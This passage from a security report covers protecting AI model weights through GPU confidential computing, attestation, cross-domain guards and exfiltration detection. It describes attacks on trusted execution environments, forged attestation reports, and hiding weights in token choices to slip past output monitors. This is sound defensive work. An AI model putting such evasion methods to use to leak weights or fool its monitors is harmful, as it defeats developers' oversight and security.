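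When the operator starts the server, the GPU boots from its root of trust, the part of the chip on which every later check depends. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The GPU also produces a signed report containing measurements, or digital fingerprints, of its firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses the private signing key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host.

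The operator next launches the developer's image as a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside the processor's TEE. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and measures the software in it. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine then opens a secure session with the GPU's firmware, using a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret key without sending it. The host carries their messages but can't derive the key from them, so it can't decrypt what follows. Nobody new can read the weights yet, because the key that decrypts them has not left the key-management system.

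Attestation then begins when a verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a number used only once. The virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own image, and ties it to the nonce so that nobody can reuse old evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values and rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked credentials. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a verifier that can also pass evidence to the chipmakers' own checking services.

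If everything matches, a key broker sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The software inside the virtual machine can then read the weights, but the host still cannot. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the driver re-encrypts them with the session key and sends them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them on arrival, and the model starts answering requests. The keys protecting the virtual machine's and GPU's memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

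The key broker is the decisive control in this sequence. The driver does not run any work until somebody sets a "ready" flag, but according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can set the flag by hand instead of through the attestation software. Attestation therefore gives little protection to a developer who stores the key in the image or hands it over before checking the evidence.

The key also needs protection after its release. In NVIDIA's version for containers, the key goes straight to the container that runs the model, but a malicious library in that container could still leak it through a covert channel. The developer can limit the damage by encrypting each copy of the weights with a different key.

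### Encrypted on the way, readable on arrival

The GPU and the processor encrypt everything they send each other. They use AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which hides the content and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message that somebody records and sends again fails the check. The encryption defends against attacks such as Hermes, which recorded traffic between the processor and the GPU.

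The GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. On the H100 and B200, they then sit unencrypted in the high-bandwidth memory inside the GPU package. Hardware access controls keep the host out, but encryption no longer protects the weights from anyone who finds a way to read that memory. According to the conclusion of NVIDIA's reference design, customer data is unencrypted only during execution, but a model that serves the public runs continuously, so its weights remain unencrypted in GPU memory the whole time.

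The RTX PRO 6000, a server card that NVIDIA also supports in confidential mode, has memory chips outside the GPU package. The card encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory as well.

### Why the GPU depends on the processor

A GPU cannot protect the weights by itself, because they pass through the server's main memory on the way in. The GPU's driver, which shares the session key with the GPU, also runs on the main processor. If the driver ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the host could read its memory, take the session key and decrypt everything sent to the GPU. To prevent this, NVIDIA requires Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) on Intel servers and Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) on AMD servers. For AMD, it recommends the SEV-SNP version, which also protects against tampering with memory.

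These TEEs stop devices, including the GPU, from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA therefore uses a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary shared memory where the driver places encrypted data for the GPU to fetch. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

A faster method would bring the GPU into the processor's TEE and encrypt the link between them in hardware, so the GPU could use the virtual machine's memory directly. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this method. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025 as a future option for Blackwell GPUs, and the software NVIDIA released that month used bounce buffers.

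Because the design has two halves, a flaw in Intel's or AMD's TEE can expose the weights even when NVIDIA's GPU works perfectly.

### One GPU, eight GPUs, a whole rack

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation. *Confidential Compute*, a list of NVIDIA's posts, dates the H100's early access to July 2023 and general access to April 2024. This first version allowed one GPU per virtual machine. A mode for eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine followed in April 2025.

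The eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs over NVLink. All eight GPUs and their four switches belong to one virtual machine, so no other tenant uses these links. A technician with the right instruments might still be able to record the unencrypted traffic. The links carry mostly intermediate results during serving, and also carry updates to the weights during training.

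According to NVIDIA's release notes, this mode can get new encryption keys only when the virtual machine restarts, and an attacker with physical or administrator access could record encrypted traffic and try to break it. A developer who keeps a serving copy running for months should therefore schedule restarts.

Published descriptions can list features that the software doesn't yet support, as happened with Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink among the features NVIDIA supported in August 2025, but the software released that month allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit described as temporary. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now includes the B200 with several GPUs, and NVIDIA said in July 2026 that B200 and B300 servers could protect up to eight.

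The next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat described it as encrypting every link among them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* notes that the Vera CPUs are NVIDIA's own Arm-compatible design. The rack therefore can't use Intel's or AMD's TEE, and NVIDIA has to supply the protection for both the CPUs and the GPUs. That leaves fewer companies to trust but makes a mistake by NVIDIA more damaging.

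| System | GPUs protected together | Links between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None | H100 generally available since April 2024 |
| Hopper, eight-GPU server | 8 | Unencrypted | Generally available since April 2025 |
| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | None | Generally available since August 2025 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Supported by July 2026 |
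| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Announced January 2026; absent from NVIDIA's list of hardware validated for confidential containers |

In October 2026 NVIDIA also extended support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an earlier rack design, and to a family of eight-GPU Rubin servers with conventional x86 processors, according to a Chinese news report from Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

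In these modes, tenants have few ways to share a server. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rules out MIG partitions and virtual GPUs, which would let tenants share a single GPU. The container version also assigns every GPU on a server to one virtual machine. Hopper can host several confidential virtual machines on one server, but each gets a single GPU, and the GPUs can't exchange data directly. This setup therefore works for a small dangerous model but not for the terabyte one.

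A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the terabyte model needs two. Traffic between the servers leaves the protected area, and under NVIDIA's container design, applications must encrypt it themselves. Eight Blackwell GPUs have enough memory for the whole model, which makes serving much simpler.

Training is harder to protect because it spans thousands of GPUs. Large training runs commonly use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards copy data directly to and from GPU memory, but confidential mode was incompatible with it in the 2025 release. Even the Vera Rubin design, as NVIDIA describes it, covers only one rack, and a frontier training run would fill many. The protection also slows the work. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, measured a performance loss of 18–32% in training, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026)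 reported a loss of 13–27% in serving.

### What the cloud companies and AMD offer

Google has offered confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs and Intel processors. Sina reports that Google is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing, and NVIDIA lists Microsoft's Hyper-V among the hypervisors for the eight-GPU Hopper mode. A developer still has to check which mode a cloud rents out, because "confidential computing" may cover one GPU or eight.

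NVIDIA named Amazon as a supporter of Rubin, but that does not necessarily mean Amazon will rent out the chip in confidential mode. Amazon's established way of protecting weights from the host is its Nitro isolation hardware. Amazon designs and runs Nitro itself, so the customer has to trust the same company that operates the cloud. NVIDIA's design divides that trust among the operator, the chipmakers and whoever controls the keys.

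In these systems, AMD supplies processors with SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's documents don't cover AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so a developer who uses those chips needs separate evidence from their makers.

Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA announced on 21 October 2026, is the offer closest to a frontier developer's needs. It lets a developer run protected workloads and manage the software on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre. Cohere, a language model developer, plans to use it in its Model Vault service. The product would combine the two main protections by keeping other tenants off the server and preventing the operator from reading its contents. NVIDIA says the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary, but does not explain on its product page what replaces the confidential virtual machine that its earlier designs rely on.

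### NVIDIA's claims and exclusions

NVIDIA claims that its confidential computing technology keeps models and data secure even on shared infrastructure. According to the 2025 release notes, dozens of functions do not work in confidential mode, so NVIDIA's claim that customers can move any model into a protected environment without changing its code is too broad. The product page itself later limits that claim to "many supported workloads".

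NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that nobody with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre should be able to read the weights or their keys through normal control of the platform. The owner of the weights must still trust the operator to keep the service running, since the operator can always cut the power or the network.

Some of these protections close routes that earlier attacks used. Confidential mode blocks the server's management controller from accessing tenant data, leaving it only basic information about the card's health. It also disables a debugging port and the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss the management controller under side-channel attacks, although it is a different problem from timing signals between tenants. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all side channels.

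It also excludes flaws in the software that runs the model, a malicious software image from the model provider, a compromised administrator of the key-release system, and physical attack. A developer should therefore run its own key-release system, outside the cloud that hosts the model. If the cloud operator runs that system too, one corrupt administrator could approve a false measurement and obtain the key.

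Nertney and Mandakolathur counted basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted on a memory or processor link, among the threats that NVIDIA's design addresses, and excluded only "sophisticated" ones, but the newer reference design excludes all physical attacks. Developers should plan as if confidential computing protects against none of them, because the operator's technicians and a state with access to the building are the most able to carry them out. RAND recommends confidential computing as one of several measures at SL4, and nothing in NVIDIA's description suggests it is sufficient on its own at that level.

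### What attestation proves

Attestation shows that a genuine chip recently started with particular firmware, software and settings. A measurement is a fingerprint of the software's bits, so changing even one bit changes the measurement. The measurement does not show whether the software is safe, so an approved serving program with a flaw still passes attestation.

A flaw in the serving program could be enough to expose the weights, since they are unencrypted inside the trusted execution environment. An intruder who takes over the program can read whatever it reads, and the hardware treats these reads as legitimate. A malicious library can do the same if it was already in the image when the developer approved it.

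The amount of software inside the protected area therefore matters. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access unencrypted weights, prompts or answers to be inside, including the virtual machine's operating system, the GPU driver and the whole serving program. NVIDIA's container version uses a stripped-down operating system to reduce possible flaws, but the serving program is large and changes often. Each update changes the measurements, so the developer has to approve the new values and withdraw the old ones. If old values stay on the approved list, an operator could start an outdated version with a known flaw and still receive the key.

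Attestation typically happens once, when the software starts. NVIDIA advises customers to repeat it regularly, which can catch a machine that has restarted in a different state. A repeat check may not detect an intruder who took over a running program without changing anything the chip measures.

The reliability of the evidence also depends on the companies that sign it. The security firm Census Labs tested an early version of Google's H100 service and could not independently verify the firmware that the checks rely on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that Hopper's confidential mode lacks public specifications.

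### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a frontier model on infrastructure they control, such as a national cloud that keeps data inside the country. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, a contract may limit what the customer does with them, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest, which it says "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

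The developer signs the manifest, which sets out the conditions under which a customer's system may decrypt the weights. The process for releasing the weight key resembles NVIDIA's. The protected software requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, then returns evidence from the processor and, if the developer requires it, from the GPU. This evidence ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for that launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocations and freshness, then encrypts the weight key so that only that launch can decrypt it.

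The developer can later withdraw access, which can stop future key releases but cannot erase weights already copied out of a protected machine.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help a developer confirm that nobody has tampered with the kit, but they don't test the protection.

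The public demonstration is much weaker evidence than OPAQUE's own run. It puts the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. To learn whether the hardware protects the weights, a developer has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use.

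Even a successful test on real hardware leaves what Pogorelec calls a sharp gap, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. An attacker with that signing key could make an unprotected machine look approved, and the broker would send it the key that decrypts the weights. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem and cites published research on physical attacks against these chips.

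## What independent tests of confidential computing have found

Attackers can extract the signing keys on which attestation depends. In 2025, researchers extracted them from a current Intel server processor using equipment that cost less than $1,000. NVIDIA's part of the system has withstood testing better so far. In the most detailed outside study, researchers found leaks around the encrypted data but recovered no weights, although they could not inspect the software that carries the weights.

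### NVIDIA's system from the outside

NVIDIA describes its confidential computing in overviews and white papers, but most of the firmware and part of the driver software are closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore reconstructed the design from the outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They presented the study at the MLSys conference in 2026, after a first version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, appeared in 2025.

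The researchers' server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. They gave a single GPU to a confidential virtual machine because the server did not yet support the eight-GPU mode. Two of NVIDIA's drivers are open source, so they added code to record exchanges with the GPU. For the closed software, they replaced the encryption library with a modified version and watched which keys it used. They compared their records with NVIDIA's patents, a conference talk and a forum post by one of its engineers.

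These sources sometimes disagree. For example, the talk and the patents differ on which security processor inside the GPU produces attestation reports. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference is harmless, but outsiders clearly have to guess at a lot.

Much of the design worked as NVIDIA describes it. The driver and the GPU establish one shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, so that different kinds of traffic use different keys. To test the firewall that keeps the host out, the researchers acted as a hostile host and tried to read all of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With confidential mode off, about 8% of 4.2 million reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors and only 1,042 returned a value. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 fields do, so the researchers could not judge the risk.

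Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All six pass through memory or connections that the host can observe.

| Traffic | What the host could observe | What it might do with this |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Message headers and queue positions, but not the encrypted contents | Follow activity, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
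| Memory transfers through the control processor | How long each transfer takes | Estimate its size |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault | Little, because faults are rare |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | The command queue of one set-up channel | Try to redirect commands, though signatures should block altered ones |
| Erasure of GPU memory | Signed but unencrypted commands, and unprotected completion signals | See when memory is being erased, and tamper with the signals |
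| CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform | Not established | Not established |

In their conference slides, Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude that the system secures "bulk data, but not always the context around it". An operator who read that context would learn something about what the GPU is doing, much as through a side channel. Tampering with command order or erasure signals would be more serious, but the researchers did not build a working attack that does this. They recommend encrypting the headers and signals too, and making all transfers take the same time regardless of size.

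The last row of the table matters most for model weights, because CUDA moves them to the GPU. This path also has the least independent evidence. The researchers saw CUDA's closed software fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's account, but they could not confirm exactly what it encrypts, and they label their description of this path as speculation.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but the paper doesn't mention a reply. Newer drivers use a separate key to sign erasure commands, whereas earlier ones reused a key from another channel. The paper doesn't say whether the report prompted this change.

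The study covers single Hopper GPUs. It does not test encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs or a training run across many servers. It assumes the processor's TEE is secure, but warns that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. It cites a dozen earlier studies that found flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

### Physical attacks on the processor

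The best-known recent attack on these TEEs exploits the deterministic memory encryption in server processors, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Someone who records the encrypted traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats, and repetitions can reveal a secret key.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. They built their setup for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000. They needed to open the server and control its operating system. A rogue technician with administrator rights might have both kinds of access, but another tenant would not.

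The attack worked on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, both of which use current DDR5 memory. On the Intel machine, the researchers extracted the key that authenticates the processor's attestation reports. The machine had every security update and was fully trusted under Intel's own checks. The researchers could use the key to sign false reports on any computer.

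The attack also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation on an Intel server pairs the processor's report with the GPU's. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

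The test shows that a genuine GPU report provides little assurance when the processor's report is false, because nothing else proves that the two came from the same machine. The researchers did not break the GPU or read any weights from its memory. Both applications relied on the same toolkit, dstack, so other key brokers might not accept such evidence.

Researchers used an interposer, a device placed on the memory connection, to recover signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD system. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it does not hide memory traffic from an interposer. On Intel machines, which have at least 16 memory channels, the interposer could observe only one at a time. That is a poor way to copy a terabyte of weights, but it is enough to capture a short key, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

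Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, used an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic encryption and concludes that fixing the problem requires changing the processor's hardware. Intel's older TEE for personal computers had stronger encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up to extend the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large models need the larger size, so the old method would not work for them.

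*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. The attack extracts the root secret used to derive the key that signs a chip's attestation reports. It works entirely through software, so it can't be dismissed as requiring physical access to the machine. The paper demonstrates the attack only on this older generation.

### Why the vendors call physical attacks out of scope

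AMD responded to the TEE.fail attack on the day it became public. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel takes the same view, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel did not give the attack an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and said that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. NVIDIA's current reference design also does not cover physical attacks.

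The vendors have a reasonable defence, since they had published these limits beforehand. *TEE Anchor* also points out that it is harder for an attacker to install a device in a guarded data centre than in a machine at home. Many of the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked belong to blockchain networks, where strangers run the servers.

Customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, but vendors say the operator must guard the building. Chuang and colleagues call this a clear gap between the hardware's guarantees and how people use it. A developer who puts a covered model on rented servers is in the same position as the blockchain users, except that the server operator has a contract to honour and a reputation to lose.

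### Gaps that the draft SL5 standard identifies

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host or has opened the server. In their draft SL5 standard, they conclude that current chips do not meet this goal. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who defeats that TEE also gets past the GPU's protection. The draft cites NVIDIA's documents for this, not tests, but TEE.fail is a practical example of the same dependence.

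Under the draft, the accelerator would control who can read its memory. It would block the host's access before decrypting incoming data and restore it only after encrypting outgoing data. It would also need tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, possibly including a mechanism that erases sensitive data when someone interferes with the chip. Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

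In a composition attack, a compromised host moves data out by combining operations that the accelerator is allowed to run individually. The draft says that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. A digital signature shows who approved an operation, but it does not follow the information as the labels in Denning's model do, so it does not specify where the result may go once the host chooses what runs next. The draft cites no demonstration of such an attack on a GPU, so this is a design weakness and not yet a known break.

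One of the two remedies Thiergart and colleagues suggest is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that does not require a developer to trust the processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence, so a compromised host cannot rearrange them. In principle, this would also make an attack like TEE.fail much less useful, because the processor would no longer hold the secrets that protect the weights. But a developer cannot add these features to the GPUs it rents today. According to the draft, hardware security features take years to develop, and buyers have to press for them while the chip is being designed.

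A developer could apply the other remedy without the chipmaker's help. The developer would fuse many small operations into a few larger programs, verify that none of them can leak data alone or in combination, and let the accelerator run nothing else. Using fewer programs reduces the number of combinations to check and might also weaken the timing signal that leaks between MIG partitions.

Fused programs probably suit serving best, because a finished model repeats the same operations for every token. Researchers who train and study models change their code constantly and would have to reverify it each time. The draft lists the feasibility of both remedies as an open question for serving and training.

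### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

Attestation also assumes that nobody can forge a chip's signature without its key. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

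Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but according to their joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

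Intel's attestation key uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, so the companies' reassurance does not cover it, but they have not said that it is affected either. BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of ECDSA key in the certificates of website authorities in March 2027. That decision concerns websites and does not show that anyone can forge a chip's signature. The published evidence does not establish whether the signatures behind attestation are secure.

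A broken signature method would be much worse than a stolen key. An attacker could forge evidence for every chip that uses the method, without touching any of them, and cancelling individual keys would not help. Replacing the method could also take longer than on the web, where a site's owner can install a new certificate. A GPU's identity key is part of the chip, and chips already in use may not be able to adopt a new method.

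The driver and the GPU agree on their session key using the same older family of cryptography. If someone later broke that key exchange, an operator who had recorded the encrypted traffic could decrypt the weights. This would matter less if the model were old by then, because a model that is dangerous today may be ordinary in five years.

Four other papers, which Anthropic released on 30 November, concern post-quantum methods based on lattice cryptography, which is unrelated to the lattices of security labels. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of NIST's standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of such methods. Chipmakers therefore still have a sound replacement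 for today's signatures.

### When one chip's keys are exposed

In TEE.fail, the stolen key worked on any computer, so an attacker does not have to steal it from the server that holds the weights. A key broker that accepts every genuine chip is only as safe as the least guarded chip of that type anywhere in the world.

A forged report shows no sign of the theft. The usual remedy is revocation, in which the chipmaker declares a certificate invalid. NVIDIA's verification software checks the status of each of the GPU's certificates through an online service, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues. Revocation helps only after the chipmaker has learned of the theft, which may be too late to protect the weights. If a flaw affects a whole generation of processors, as on Milan, the developer may have to stop accepting that generation.

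Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers approve individual processors they know are in secure places, or at least check where a machine is. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. A list of approved processors makes a key taken from an unlisted processor useless, but a key taken from a listed one still works.

Such a list is practical for training, where the developer knows its machines in advance and keeps them for weeks. During serving, capacity moves between sites and operators replace failed parts, so the list changes constantly. The developer must also trust whoever reports that a new chip is in the right building.

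### What confidential computing adds against each adversary

Confidential computing is a second barrier against other tenants. A tenant who escaped from a virtual machine and took over the host should find the weights encrypted in main memory and the GPU's memory inaccessible. This protection is most useful in serving, where tenants are more likely to share a server. It does not hide timing signals, and the attack on Milan showed that software alone can sometimes reach a processor's most protected secrets.

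Confidential computing takes the most access away from the operator's remote administrators. In the H100 tests, they would have seen mainly headers, timing and signals, though nobody outside NVIDIA has fully checked the path that carries the weights. A technician who can open the server and also controls its software is much harder to stop. The operator can assign physical access and software control to different people, lock the racks and require two staff members for every repair. But the developer then depends on the operator to enforce those rules, unless the developer puts its own guards in the building.

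A state can afford far better equipment than second-hand parts, and it can recruit the technician. Confidential computing still makes it harder for a state to steal the weights, because a bribed administrator or a stolen password may no longer be enough. It is therefore worth using, but not on its own. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require protections that current commercial accelerators lack, and they do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

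## Cross-domain guards and limits on outgoing data

A model has to exchange data with the outside world even on servers that no other tenant shares. Training needs new data, serving sends out answers, and a thief who has taken over a server can try to send the weights out by the same route. Governments protect such routes with cross-domain guards, which are approved devices that check and filter data passing between networks of different sensitivity. Guards work best on short messages in fixed formats, but most of an AI cluster's traffic is free text, code or large arrays of numbers. The draft SL5 standard therefore relies on a simpler control for the weights, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

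### How a guard handles a message

Suppose a training cluster sends a status message to an office network once a minute, giving a job number and the percentage of the run completed. A guard between the two networks would handle it in six steps:

1. It receives the message and ends the network connection there, so that no connection runs straight through to the office.
2. It checks the format and rejects anything that does not consist of exactly those two fields.
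3. It filters the content. The percentage must be a whole number from 0 to 100, and the job number must match a job that is running.
4. It applies the release rules, which might let the office see some jobs but not others.
5. It passes the message on over a new connection, or holds it for a person to review.
6. It logs the message and the decision.

Forcepoint's *Data Guard* (2024), a datasheet for a commercial guard, lists validation rules that the customer can adapt, auditing, and a feature that rebuilds files from their contents instead of forwarding the originals. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, developers must leave no way around the filters and must build each filtering function independently, so that one flaw does not defeat the whole device.

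The fixed format limits how much data a thief could smuggle out. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. A thief who controlled the cluster and chose every value would need more than 2 million years to send the terabyte of weights this way, but only about 40 minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key.

### One-way devices

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. In a typical design, a light source on the sending side transmits signals through an optical fibre to a sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so a software flaw cannot make the diode send data backwards. Bachicha, who leads work on cross-domain transfers at Sandia National Laboratories, names diodes and hand-carried media among the ways to move data between separate networks.

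Ordinary network connections need the receiver to send back confirmation of what has arrived. A diode blocks these replies, so software on the sending side has to end the connection there, and software on the other side starts a new one. The sender gets no confirmation that the data got through.

A diode that points into the cluster uses hardware to enforce the military rule against writing down, which means sending data to a lower security level. It lets training data in and stops the weights from leaving through the device, but poisoned data can still get in. A diode that points outwards protects the cluster from hostile input but lets a thief send the weights out. Serving needs both directions, since prompts have to enter and answers have to leave. An operator can install two diodes side by side with filters between them, but secrecy then depends on the filters again.

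### What US accreditation certifies

One office of the US National Security Agency sets the security requirements for guards and oversees their testing. It also advises federal agencies and studies threats to guards, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. Its Raise the Bar strategy covers how companies design and build guards, how laboratories assess them and how agencies use them. The strategy applies to every guard that protects classified US government information and every guard sold for export.

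According to Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems, the office first published the Raise the Bar requirements in 2018. A White House memorandum of January 2022 then required agencies to report their progress in meeting them. According to slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, the memorandum also made the office responsible for a government-wide testing programme, so that all guards undergo the same tests.

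Guards that meet the requirements go on the office's baseline list. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that its X-ARBITOR guard was added to the list after months of laboratory assessment. The listing indicates that the guard complies with Raise the Bar and lets military sites choose it for transfers involving secret and top secret networks.

Accreditation is much weaker evidence of how well a guard would protect a particular AI cluster. The customer still chooses the release rules, and even a well-built guard will release whatever a badly written rule allows. A guard's approval is also tied to particular formats. Broadcom sells software that translates other formats into the approved one, because new applications and protocol changes can otherwise require recertifying the guard. Serving software changes often, so this would be a regular expense for an AI developer.

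Outsiders also have trouble judging how demanding the requirements are, because the office keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a network of the US intelligence agencies. Accreditation does not enable a filter to detect a secret restated in ordinary prose.

### Prompts, answers, training data and checkpoints

A guard can limit the length of a prompt, remove unexpected characters and reject attachments, but it cannot reliably recognise a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's restrictions. Jailbreaks mainly threaten the integrity of the model's work, not secrecy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating robustness for boundary controls* names leaks from a more sensitive network to a less sensitive one as the primary risk of connecting them, but notes that systems needing high integrity also require controlled data flows.

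Answers are the harder problem for secrecy. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 131,000 (roughly 2¹⁷) can carry up to 17 bits. An attacker who controls the serving software could use that capacity to send pieces of the weights instead of real answers. A guard might detect gibberish, but normal-looking text can also hide data in the choice between equally natural words, and program code can hide it in names and comments. In a list of numbers, a filter often cannot tell a meaningful value from an encoded one.

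*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting exfiltration by testing whether the model would really have produced a given answer. Language models usually pick among likely words using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A checker that has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore predict most of the choices. Because the checker needs the weights, the developer has to protect it as carefully as the serving copy.

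*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that an operator can apply after every answer and that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Across four models, the test quickly raised an alarm whenever the simulated attacker did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token remained undetected after 250 answers.

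At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing 5 million tokens a second would take about 20 months to leak a terabyte, even if the attacker controlled the whole service. Such a theft would involve billions of answers, so 250 answers are too few to tell whether the test would eventually catch it. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

Training data raises a different problem, because a hostile document can look like an ordinary one. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated detectors then scan it for adversarial content, meaning poisoned training data, jailbreaks and inputs designed to mislead a model. The rule covers text, code, images, audio, video and structured data, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Anything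 the detectors flag goes into quarantine for human review.

The amount of data limits how thorough this review can be. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 10 billion harmless web pages, reviewers would have 10 million pages to check. At a minute each, that is more than 90 years of full-time work for one person. The draft allows the developer to review a sample instead, if it is large enough to show how well the detectors work.

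Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detecting adversarial content remains an open research problem and that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The draft therefore asks developers to fund research and to record which version of a detector checked which data, so they can recheck the data when a better detector is available. If the new detector finds poison in data already used to train a model, the developer may have to repeat part of the training.

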